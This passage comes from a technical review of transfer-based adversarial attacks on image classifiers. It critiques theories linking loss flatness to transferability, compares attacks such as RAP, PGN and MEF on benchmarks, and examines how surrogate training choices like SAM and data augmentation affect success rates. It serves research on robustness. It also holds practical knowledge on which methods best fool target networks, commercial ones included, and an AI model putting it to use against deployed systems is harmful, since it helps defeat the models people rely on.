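- **First-order gradient:** (1 + C) times the average of ‖δ‖²‖∇log F(x + δ)‖², which depends on the surrogate's slope at the adversarial example.
- **Second-order gradient:** twice the average of ‖δ‖² × Σᵢ |∂²log F(x + δ)/∂xᵢ²|, which adds up the size of the curvature along each pixel.

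Here F(x + δ) is the probability that the surrogate gives the correct label, so log F is just the loss with its sign reversed. The number C is at most 1. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The probability density of natural images has an upper limit.
2. The gradient of that density has an upper limit too.
3. An adversarial example is never more probable in nature than the original image.
4. The target's loss on the adversarial example is no higher than the surrogate's.
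5. The surrogate resembles a ResNet, with layers that apply a linear transformation followed by ReLU.

Fan and colleagues derive the second assumption from the first, but a density with an upper limit can still be arbitrarily steep. This matters little, because the two limits affect the bound only through C. The fourth assumption usually holds, though an individual example can work better on the target than on the surrogate.

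Only the last two parts depend on the perturbation's direction. Fan and colleagues measure flatness by the first-order part, so an example can be flat and still have a large second-order part. They illustrate this with sin(x²). At x = 0 its slope is 0 and its curvature is 2, while near x = 0.81 its slope is about 1.28 and its curvature is 0. Minimising the slope alone leads to the first point, but the sum of slope and curvature is lower at the second.

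From this they conclude that flatness doesn't guarantee better transfer. That is correct, but it's much weaker than the claim that flatness doesn't help. Suppose the first-order part of the bound is 4, the second-order part is 1 and the remaining part is 4. Reducing the first-order part to 1 lowers the bound from 9 to 6 if nothing else changes, but raises it to 11 if the second-order part grows to 6. In either case, we can't tell whether the actual gap grows or shrinks, because it can be anywhere below the bound. Only experiments can show whether real attacks usually face this trade-off.

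Fan and colleagues also use the bound to derive a minimum for the target's loss, but this step looks wrong. They state that the target's squared loss is at least the surrogate's squared loss minus K, where K is the sum of the three parts. If the loss is 4 on the surrogate and 2 on the target, the squared gap is 4, so the gap bound allows K to be as low as 4. The formula would then put the target's squared loss at 12 or more, when it is 4. For a single image, a squared gap of at most K does imply that the target's loss is at least the surrogate's loss minus √K, which here is 4 − 2 = 2.

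The dispute is partly about what "flat" means. RAP and PGN look for flatness throughout a neighbourhood. Under that definition, a peak with high curvature isn't flat even if its slope is zero at the top, so the second-order part is another measure of flatness, and the theorem is an argument for measuring flatness over a region instead of at a point.

Fan and colleagues' own attack follows that advice. TPA maximises

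L(z) − λ × (the average gradient length at random points near z),

which they expect to limit both the slope and the curvature. It isn't a strict guarantee, since a gradient that oscillates as 0.01 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01 in size but has a curvature of up to 10. In practice TPA seems to work very well. Fan and colleagues report an average success rate of 90% against transformers, which they believe no earlier transfer attack had reached. So the paper that questions flatness is also evidence that an attack can benefit from seeking it.

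*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (ICCV 2025) similarly criticises RAP and PGN for ignoring higher-order geometry. It includes the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels in the attack's objective.

### Theories in which flatness helps

Qiu and colleagues answer Fan and colleagues with a theorem of their own. It limits the gap between the two networks' losses by a sum over derivatives of every order n, starting with the loss itself at n = 0:

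|gap| ≤ the sum over n of (‖δ‖ⁿ/n!) × [surrogate flatness + model difference + target flatness].

They conclude that making the surrogate's loss flat is both necessary and sufficient for better transfer in practice. The theorem doesn't support this, since it is another upper bound with terms the attacker can't control. They also say Fan and colleagues considered only first-order flatness, although the earlier bound has an explicit second-order part.

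A bigger problem is that the theorem measures flatness around the original image x, whereas MEF looks for flatness around the adversarial example. An attacker with a fixed surrogate can't change how flat the loss is around x. If anything, the theorem is a reason to train a smoother surrogate.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that the loss itself (n = 0) matters most, because the factor ‖δ‖ⁿ/n! shrinks quickly as n grows when ‖δ‖ is far below 1. That holds if ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. But they measure the gradients by Euclidean length, and a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 has a Euclidean length of about 24, which makes the factor for n = 2 about 300.

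A more careful theory comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, an extension of the original RAP work. They treat networks as random draws from a distribution. The attacker has a sample of surrogates and wants a low "adversarial risk", meaning a low expected failure of the attack, over the distribution of targets. In outline, their bound is

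target risk ≤ average risk on the surrogates + sharpness around the adversarial example + surrogate–target discrepancy.

The sharpness term comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse something can perform on new data than on the data used to choose it. Here, the adversarial example is chosen using surrogate models, which take the place of the data. The discrepancy term is needed because PAC-Bayes assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Zheng and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target violate this assumption even if both were trained on the same images.

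On this theory, flatness helps if the attacker also limits the discrepancy. Zheng and colleagues limit it by choosing surrogates with different weaknesses, both within and between families of networks. Their attack, DRAP, then computes a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate. In their ablation experiments, which remove parts of the attack to measure their contributions, both searching for flatness and using diverse surrogates improved transfer. They also report large gains over 23 other attacks on ImageNet-type images and CIFAR-10.

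The theory says least about the common case of a single surrogate. The PAC-Bayes result they start from includes a penalty of

√[(KL + ln(n/q)) ÷ (2(n − 1))],

where n is the number of surrogates, q is the chance that the bound fails, and KL measures how far the attacker's choice has moved from one made before seeing the surrogates. Even with KL at zero and q at 5%, the penalty is 0.85 for four surrogates and 0.27 for fifty, on a scale where the worst possible risk is 1. With one surrogate, the formula divides by zero. The theory therefore explains why flatness and diverse surrogates might work together, but can't show that flatness alone makes an attack from one ResNet-50 transfer.

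This bound is similar in structure to that of Fan and colleagues, since both include the local shape of the surrogate's loss and the difference between the networks. The two papers emphasize different but compatible points, that flatness isn't enough on its own and that it helps when the other factors are under control.

### Flat in the wrong place

Even if wide, high peaks in the loss transfer well, an attack can end up on a small plateau that only resembles one. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* describes such "flat-yet-sharp" regions, where the loss drops steeply around the plateau. For example, the loss might be 4 within 0.05 of the adversarial example and fall to 0.5 by a distance of 0.06. An attack that checks only the plateau will find it perfectly flat, but the example won't fool a target model whose loss is shifted by 0.06.

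The paper blames PGN's reliance on gradients, which it regards as local information, and combines the two kinds of measure:

β × (largest rise in the attacker's loss nearby) + (1 − β) × ξ × (longest gradient nearby).

The attacker's loss is −L, so the first part is large when the surrogate's loss drops sharply close by. But the loss can't change by more than the distance moved times the steepest slope on the path. If PGN found the largest gradient norm in its neighbourhood, a small value would rule out a sharp drop anywhere inside. PGN can therefore miss a sharp drop near a plateau only if the drop lies outside the neighbourhood or between the few points it samples. The problem seems to lie more in the radius and the sampling than in the use of gradients. The new attack also samples neighbours differently, so its advantage over six other attacks on ImageNet-type images doesn't come from the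 combined measure alone.

According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, PGN flattens the surrogate's loss around the adversarial example but also lowers the peak, which weakens the attack. The paper proposes sampling nearby images in the uphill direction given by the previous sample's gradient, whereas RAP and the search behind MEF look downhill. Both MEF and the uphill method reportedly transfer better than PGN, so deliberately seeking the nearby point with the lowest loss can't be essential.

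Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, extend the idea of flatness from the neighbourhood of a point to the whole path across the loss surface from the current image to the nearby minimum. Their attack penalises low-loss points along this path. They report the best results in all their experiments, but most papers introducing an attack report the same.

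### Rankings under common settings

Such claims are hard to compare because each group chooses its own images, targets and competing attacks. For example, Fan and colleagues report that a momentum attack crafted on a ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer 43.1% of the time, while Wang and colleagues report 14.5% for the same type of attack, surrogate and target. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests 27 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, by default, 10 updates.

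MEF came first with an average success rate of 77.5%, PGN second with 70.6% and RAP tenth with 53.6%. These averages include the surrogate and five defences. The table instead gives the mean percentage over the seven other ordinarily trained networks, along with percentages for selected targets.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network | Mean of seven ordinary targets |
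|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 19.6 |
| Momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 34.3 |
| Gradient norm penalty (GNP) | 68.9 | 45.8 | 16.9 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 | 54.6 |
| RAP | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23.8 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 58.4 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 73.6 | 49.0 | 75.7 |
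| MEF | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 86.7 |

MEF leads by a large margin, and none of its authors worked on the benchmark. Xiaosen Wang and Zhijin Ge worked on both the benchmark and PGN. PGN's mean over the seven targets is 75.7%, nearly the same as the 75.8% for FGSRA, an attack that averages gradients from images with altered frequencies.

GNP and PGN both penalise long gradients, and Qiu and colleagues write both objectives with the same formula, but PGN's mean is 33 points higher. PGN also averages gradients from random nearby images, which may account for most of the difference. Variance tuning also beats GNP. It has no explicit flatness penalty, but it corrects each update using the average gradient in the neighbourhood.

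Averaging nearby gradients and seeking flatness aren't really separate techniques, though. The average of the gradients in a neighbourhood is the gradient of the average loss there, so an attacker who follows it raises the average loss, as FEM and APP do by design. The benchmark therefore supports attacking a whole neighbourhood instead of a single point, but it gives much less support to any particular measure of flatness.

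Giving attacks the same number of updates doesn't give them the same amount of computation, since some compute one gradient per update and others compute dozens. A limit of 10 updates would also handicap RAP, whose original version used 2,500 gradient computations. But RAP also trailed PGN in Qiu and colleagues' tests, by almost 10 points, even though it used 3,100 gradient computations and PGN used 400.

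Flat examples have a much smaller advantage against an adversarially trained target. MEF beats the basic iterative method by 61 points on ViT but by only 8 on the adversarially trained network, where PGN does slightly better than MEF. OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, beats all the gradient-based attacks. It averages 96.5% on the seven ordinary targets, including 90.6% on ViT. Because of its random perturbations, OPS also attacks a neighbourhood, but its transformations reach images far outside the small box that RAP, PGN and MEF search.

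### Flat examples on a flat surrogate

In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with a perturbation limit of 4/255, RAP raised the average success rate from 17.8% to 26.2% with an ordinary surrogate and from 48.8% to 56.2% with a large-neighbourhood SAM surrogate.

SAM therefore added 31 points to the basic attack and 30 to RAP. Flat weights helped almost as much when the attack also searched for flat examples, which supports Gubri and colleagues' inference that the two kinds of flatness help in different ways.

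The benefits of RAP and a SAM surrogate may still overlap somewhat. RAP's gains in percentage points are hard to compare because the success rate started at 18% on the ordinary surrogate and 49% on the SAM one. The share of failures removed suggests that RAP helped the SAM surrogate more (14%, against 10% on the ordinary one). But the ratio of successes to failures suggests that it helped the ordinary surrogate more, since RAP multiplied that ratio by 1.6 there and only 1.3 on the SAM surrogate. In the LGV study, surrogates whose weights lay in flatter regions of the loss also produced adversarial examples in wider regions of high loss, which is some sign of a link between the two kinds of flatness.

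RAP may also be a poor test of whether flat examples transfer better. Ordinary momentum did slightly better on the same surrogates, at 26.8% and 59.6%, and PGN and MEF have since outperformed RAP by a wide margin. If RAP failed to find very flat examples at this small budget, SAM could still have helped partly by producing them. Measuring how quickly the loss falls around all four sets of adversarial examples would settle this. If RAP's examples on the ordinary surrogate were as flat as the basic attack's on the SAM surrogate, most of SAM's 31-point gain would have to come from something else, such as greater gradient similarity.

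## What generalisation theory does and does not explain

Ge and colleagues justified flat adversarial examples with an analogy that treats the surrogate as the training data and the target as the test data. Much of the interest in flatness comes from this analogy.

| | Learning | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher or attacker adjusts | The network's weights | The pixels of one image |
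| What guides the adjustment | Training images | The surrogate |
| What the result must work on | Test images | The target |
| Aim | Low loss | High loss |

In the analogy, the pixels take the place of the weights, so it doesn't directly imply that the surrogate's own weights should lie in a flat region. An argument for this from generalisation needs two further claims: that flat weights help a network classify new images, and that networks that classify new images better also make better surrogates. Theorists have argued about the first claim for years, and several experiments on surrogates contradict the second. The misalignment hypothesis needs neither claim because it appeals to the shape of the loss around the image.

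### Why flat minima might generalise

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima correspond to simple networks. If a weight can lie anywhere in a wide interval without raising the training loss, it takes few digits to write down. A weight between −1 and 1 needs only ten possible values, or about 3.3 bits, if it can be off by 0.1 either way, but a thousand values, or about 10 bits, if it can be off by only 0.001. A network with a short description can memorise fewer accidental details of its training set, so its training loss should be a better guide to its test loss.

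The best-known evidence comes from Keskar and colleagues, who trained the same networks with ordinary batches and with batches containing a tenth of the training data. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but the large-batch networks ended up at sharper minima and were up to about 5 percentage points less accurate on test data. This shows only a correlation between sharpness and test accuracy, because batch size also changes the noise in training and how far the weights move.

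Foret and colleagues justified SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies most naturally to a network with random noise in its weights. Wide noise makes the description of the trained network less specific, and the theory rewards that with a smaller penalty. But wide noise also raises the training loss unless the surrounding region is flat. In outline, their result is

test loss at w ≤ highest training loss within ρ of w + a penalty that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ².

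SAM minimises the first term on the right. The theorem assumes that adding noise to the weights doesn't lower the test loss on average, which is reasonable for a trained network.

The penalty is so large that the bound guarantees nothing about a real network. For a network with k weights and n training images, it is roughly

√[k × ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) ÷ n].

With 10 million weights, 50,000 images and ‖w‖ equal to ρ, the penalty is about 12, although the loss can be at most 1. Real weight vectors are much longer than ρ, which makes the penalty even larger. The bound explains why SAM is sensible to try, but the evidence that SAM works is experimental. The bound also covers only new images, not new networks.

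### The same network with a different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the most basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Consider the small network w₂ · relu(w₁x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten leaves the output unchanged for every x, because relu(10x) = 10 · relu(x). For example, the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output.

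Now add one training example with x = 1 and y = 1, and the loss ½(output − y)². Both sets of weights have a loss of zero. The curvature is w₂² in the direction of w₁ and w₁² in the direction of w₂:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Curvature along w₁ | Curvature along w₂ | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can increase one curvature of the loss a hundredfold without changing the network's outputs. Larger scaling factors increase it further, so a network that generalises well can sit at an arbitrarily sharp minimum. The same objection applies to explaining transfer by flatness, because the original and rescaled networks have identical adversarial examples.

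Ordinary training doesn't usually produce such lopsided weights. Weight decay favours (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, over (10, 0.1), whose squared length is 100.01. But smaller changes of scale happen during training. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying all its weights by c leaves the predictions unchanged and divides the layer's curvature by c², so when weight decay shrinks those weights by 10%, the curvature rises by 23%.

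In their work on early stopping, Gubri and colleagues measured the raw Hessian of networks with batch normalisation, so shrinking weights could account for some of the slow climb in sharpness after each learning-rate cut. They don't report the size of the weights, so we can't tell how much.

Adaptive sharpness removes the problem by letting each weight move only in proportion to its size. In the example, this multiplies each curvature by the square of the corresponding weight. At (10, 0.1), that gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 in one direction and 100 × 0.01 = 1 in the other, the same as at (1, 1). Two networks that differ only by this rescaling then get the same score, so it at least makes sense to ask whether flatter networks transfer better.

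The success of SAM surrogates doesn't seem to depend on raw sharpness. AGSAM, whose neighbourhood scales with the weights, produced slightly better surrogates than plain SAM on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But Gubri and colleagues didn't compute adaptive sharpness for any of their surrogates, so they leave open whether that measure ranks them correctly.

### Is flatness what makes SAM work?

A sharpness measure that avoids the rescaling problem can still fail to predict generalisation. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested many versions of adaptive sharpness on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on large pretrained models after fine-tuning. Overall, sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate, which can accompany better or worse generalisation depending on the setup. In several cases,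 sharper networks did better on test data from a different distribution.

Both findings are relevant to transfer. Transfer from an ordinary surrogate peaks when the learning rate changes, so sharpness may partly be a marker for the learning rate there too. And a target with an unfamiliar architecture is more like test data from a different distribution than ordinary test data.

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks on a simple problem in which each input is a string of +1s and −1s and the label is the product of the first two. In the plainest network, the flattest solutions all generalise. With bias terms added, some of the flattest solutions failed on new data, and so did the ones SAM found. With a form of layer normalisation, some of the flattest solutions still failed, but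 SAM found ones that generalised. Flatness alone can't explain SAM's success in that last case, because equally flat solutions failed.

The same doubt applies to the success of SAM surrogates. SAM lowers sharpness, but it also changes which solution training finds, and either could improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues acknowledge the controversy and suggest studying the side effects of minimising sharpness.

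The dispute was still open in 2026. A comparison by Cheng and colleagues that year gave some support to flatness, if researchers measure it over a finite distance and combine it with a measure of complexity. Other researchers have been studying what else SAM does. Much of the earlier theory, including work from 2025, covers losses such as squared error, which can have a minimum at finite weights. The logistic loss, a two-class relative of the cross-entropy used to train most surrogates, keeps falling on separable data as the weights grow without limit.

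*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) analyses that case in a simple network that multiplies each input coordinate by one weight per layer. With one layer, SAM ends up favouring the same direction as ordinary gradient descent. With two layers, the directions can differ, even for a single training example with coordinates 1 and 2. On that example, gradient descent comes to rely on the larger coordinate, but SAM can come to rely on the smaller one or shrink both weights towards zero.

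The easiest version to follow limits SAM's shift separately for each weight. Suppose both layers start with the same positive weight for a given coordinate. Moon and colleagues show that, in effect, this weight grows if it starts above ρ and shrinks to zero if it starts below. With ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.2 for the smaller coordinate and 0.8 for the larger, the network learns to use only the smaller one.

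The usual version of SAM, which limits the length of the whole shift, favours the same direction as gradient descent if it reaches zero loss. Before then, it can rely on the smaller coordinates first and gradually move to the larger ones. Surrogates train for a limited number of epochs, so this temporary preference could matter more than the final one.

It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM helps attackers by favouring robust features. A perturbation of size 1 can defeat a classifier that uses only the coordinate of size 1, but not one that uses only the coordinate of size 2. In this example, SAM may spend part of its training on the less robust feature. However, a linear network with one training example is much simpler than a ResNet, and the supporting experiments that Moon and colleagues report on real data don't test transfer.

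### Early stopping as regularisation

Early stopping has an older theory of its own, which doesn't involve flatness. In linear regression, the squared loss is a bowl with curvature λ in each of several perpendicular directions. If gradient descent starts at zero with a learning rate η, then after t steps it has covered this fraction of the distance to the best-fitting weight in a given direction:

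1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

With η = 0.1 and t = 50, the fraction is 99.5% for λ = 1 and about 5% for λ = 0.01. After 5,000 steps, it is 99.3% for λ = 0.01. Gradient descent therefore learns the high-curvature directions first, and stopping early leaves the low-curvature ones mostly unlearned.

Early stopping can improve predictions because λ is small in directions where the training inputs vary little. The data constrain the weight less in those directions, so random label errors affect it more. The standard error of the fitted weight is ten times as large for λ = 0.01 as for λ = 1. Stopping after 50 steps discards most of both the noise and any real signal in the λ = 0.01 direction.

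Weight decay works in nearly the same way as early stopping. With a penalty of strength κ, the fraction learned is λ/(λ + κ). Setting κ = 1/(ηt), which is 0.2 here, gives 83% for λ = 1 and 4.8% for λ = 0.01.

This reasoning might also apply to surrogates. The patterns a surrogate learns first would be those that the data strongly support, which other networks should learn too. Patterns learned late would depend more on chance details of one training run. Adversarial examples made with a surrogate from early in training would then transfer better. This explanation resembles the robust-features view, but it depends on how strongly the data support a pattern rather than how well the pattern resists perturbation.

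The theory doesn't fit the timing. How much gradient descent learns in the weak directions depends roughly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In the example, 125 steps would cover 11.8% of the distance for λ = 0.01, more than twice as much as 50 steps. By analogy, a surrogate trained for 125 epochs at the high rate should have picked up many more late patterns than one trained for 50. Yet Gubri and colleagues found that transfer reached a similar peak in both cases after they cut the learning rate, and that it levelled off without falling when they never cut it. In the regression model, a cut only slows learning, so it can't produce a sudden jump.

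Adversarial training shows a pattern much closer to the one in surrogates. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that a network's resistance to attack on test images peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then fell while resistance on training images kept improving. Accuracy on ordinary test images didn't show the same decline. They also found that stopping at the right moment could match the gains from most newer versions of adversarial training.

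The resemblance is striking, but Rice and colleagues measured how well a network resists attacks on itself, while transfer depends on how well its adversarial examples fool other networks. Their result shows that a low learning rate can let a network overfit in a way that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal. Something similar might happen to ordinary surrogates, but they were never trained to resist attacks and have no such resistance to lose, so the explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

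### When accuracy and transfer part

A more accurate classifier is not always a better surrogate, so an attacker cannot simply choose the most accurate network available. Gubri and colleagues found that the natural accuracy of their CIFAR-10 surrogate rose at the end of training, while transfer fell. An attacker who kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy would have chosen a late checkpoint and lost most of the benefit of early stopping.

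Accuracy also does not explain SAM's success. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with SAM at the original neighbourhood size reached 70.3% accuracy, slightly above the 69.8% from ordinary training. The larger neighbourhood lowered accuracy to 67.9% but improved transfer. Gubri and colleagues saw the same drop in accuracy with GSAM, ASAM and AGSAM.

The next table compares an ordinary surrogate with one trained with SAM in four cases. The ResNet results come from Gubri and colleagues, who used large-neighbourhood SAM and an attack budget of 4/255. The vision transformer results come from Zhang and colleagues, who used a budget of 16/255 and averaged over four convolutional targets. All values are percentages.

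| Surrogate | Natural accuracy, ordinary → SAM | Success rate, ordinary → SAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.5 → 94.6 | 56.1 → 85.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.7 → 74.5 | 17.8 → 48.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 84.5 → 80.2 | 39.3 → 65.9 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 80.7 → 73.7 | 38.6 → 55.8 |

In three of the four cases, the less accurate network is the much better surrogate, though for the transformers SAM isn't the only difference in training. Better transfer doesn't have to mean lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, large-neighbourhood AGSAM was both the most accurate of the SAM variants, at 95.9%, and the best surrogate.

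In the 24 combinations of target and budget that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the correlation between natural accuracy and success rate ranged from −0.26 to 0.29, so accuracy alone never explained more than about 8% of the variation. For all eight targets, the correlation was positive at a budget of 4/255 and negative at 16/255.

Most of these surrogates were good classifiers, which limits what the correlations can show. Accuracy must still matter among poor classifiers, but once a network classifies well, a few more percentage points of accuracy are little help in predicting how well its adversarial examples will transfer.

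### Weight decay

Stronger weight decay does not consistently improve transfer, which is evidence against the idea that regularisation in general does. Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with seven strengths of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005. The best strength for the two larger networks was 0.0005, the value they had used for the targets. ResNet-18 did better with a lighter penalty, which they suggest lets a small network imitate the more complex functions of the larger targets.

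In the linear theory, early stopping and weight decay are nearly equivalent, so the experiment's finding that stronger weight decay isn't useful in practice is further evidence that early stopping doesn't help surrogates for the reason it helps regression. But weight decay acts differently in networks with batch normalisation. Shrinking the weights before a normalised layer makes each gradient step larger relative to the weights, much as a higher learning rate would, but doesn't restrain the function. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a restraint closer to the one in regression would help.

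The best weight decay for the surrogate may also reflect a match with the target's weight decay more than the right amount of regularisation. Gubri and colleagues didn't vary the targets' weight decay. If they had trained the targets at 0.0001 and the best surrogates had also used 0.0001, matching would be the better explanation.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation is the clearest case in which better generalisation goes with worse transfer. It alters the training examples so that a network can't simply memorise them. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds:

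- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels.
- Cutout hides a random region of the image.
- Label smoothing moves some of the probability from the correct label to the others.

They trained surrogates with five strengths of each. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over four targets, at a budget of 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for ImageNette.

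| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, weakest | CIFAR-10, strongest | ImageNette, weakest | ImageNette, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 55 | 55 | 27 | 27 |
| Cutout | 53 | 38 | 26 | 23 |
| Mixup | 36 | 19 | 17 | 10 |
| Label smoothing | 35 | 33 | 11 | 9 |
| CutMix | 30 | 13 | 14 | 8 |

Augmentation lowers every average, and the strongest CutMix reduces the CIFAR-10 rate to less than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues report that the strong augmentations with the smallest gaps between training and test performance transferred worst. CutMix lowered the success rate against Alibaba's commercial service at 16/255 from 52.2% to 29.2%.

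They argue that the altered training distribution turns the surrogate's input gradients away from those of ordinary targets, as in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, and to between 0.035 and 0.047 with the other three methods. Cutout is the only one of the four that doesn't change the labels, so changing labels seems to reduce the similarity most.

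If this explanation is right, an augmented surrogate should do well against a target trained with the same augmentation, but the results are mixed. Mixup surrogates had a higher cosine similarity with a Mixup-trained VGG-16 than ordinary surrogates did (0.160 compared with 0.038), but their adversarial examples fooled it less often (54% of the time compared with 69%). CutMix and label-smoothed surrogates also did worse than ordinary ones against matching targets. Only Cutout surrogates did better, by a small margin.

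Input smoothness may explain part of this, because Mixup and CutMix mostly made CIFAR-10 networks less smooth. It can't explain why label smoothing reduced transfer, since label smoothing made networks smoother on both datasets. The most accurate pretrained networks often owe some of their accuracy to heavy augmentation, so an attacker who chooses a surrogate by its accuracy may get poorer transfer.

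### The case that better generalisation helps

*On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wang and Farnia, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, but it uses "generalisation" in a different sense. It argues, with a theorem and experiments, that a surrogate whose performance drops less between training and test data produces more transferable adversarial examples.

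The theorem concerns a whole recipe for attacks, a rule that assigns a perturbation to every image and label. Wang and Farnia score a recipe by its effect on the most resistant classifier in some class:

score = the lowest average loss that any classifier in the class can reach on the perturbed images.

The recipe's generalisation error is its score on n training images minus its score over the whole distribution of images. The theorem puts an upper bound on this error for recipes derived from a surrogate, and the bound grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. With eight layers of norm 1.5, the product is about 26, and capping every norm at 1 reduces it to 1.

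So the theorem concerns generalisation from training images to test images, not from the surrogate to the target. The score depends on other networks, but a small error doesn't make the score high. A recipe that leaves every image unchanged would generalise well by this definition without fooling any network. To show that smaller norms improve transfer, one would also have to show that they don't lower the score on the training images by more than they reduce the error. The theorem doesn't show this, and Wang and Farnia expect stronger regularisation to lower the training score.

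Their experiments use the gap between the surrogate's training and test accuracy. They trained AlexNet and Inception surrogates on half of each training set and ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-18 targets on the other half, so no surrogate shared training images with its target. They either capped the surrogate's spectral norms or stopped its training early. Both methods reduced the gap and improved transfer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

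Wang and Farnia adversarially trained all their surrogates and stopped each one when it performed best on validation images. For Gubri and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 surrogate, the same rule would choose a copy from late in training, when transfer had already declined. Early stopping helped in both studies, but they stopped different kinds of network for different reasons.

The size of the accuracy gap also doesn't predict the size of the benefit. The table shows results for AlexNet surrogates, trained against a multi-step attack and tested on VGG-16. The gap is in percentage points and the success rate in per cent.

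| Dataset and method | Accuracy gap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, capped norms | 54.5 → 34.2 | 10.5 → 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10, early stopping | 57.9 → 6.1 | 9.8 → 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100, capped norms | 78.9 → 60.1 | 22.9 → 32.3 |
| CIFAR-100, early stopping | 76.4 → 9.1 | 25.2 → 29.4 |
| SVHN, capped norms | 29.8 → 19.9 | 21.1 → 27.6 |
| SVHN, early stopping | 30.7 → 3.0 | 21.1 → 25.6 |

Early stopping nearly closed the gap on all three datasets, while capping the norms left most of it. Yet capping the norms improved transfer at least as much as early stopping did on every dataset. With Inception surrogates, early stopping did better on the two CIFAR datasets and capping the norms did better on SVHN.

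A growing gap between training and test accuracy could still explain the late decline in transfer, even though test accuracy is rising. Suppose an ordinary surrogate has 92% training accuracy and 88% test accuracy just after a learning-rate cut, and 100% and 94% at the end of training. Its gap has grown from 4 points to 6. Li and colleagues' success in ranking saved copies of a network by their gap also fits this explanation.

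Data augmentation is much harder to reconcile with the idea that a smaller generalisation gap improves transfer, because the augmented surrogates with the smallest gaps transferred worst. Zhang and colleagues explain the success of capped norms differently. The product of the spectral norms limits how strongly a network's outputs can respond to changes in the image, so capping the norms tends to smooth the network in input space. Strong augmentation also narrows the gap, but it turns the surrogate's gradients away from the target's. On this account, the smaller gap is a side effect in both cases, and transfer depends on how training changes the input gradients.
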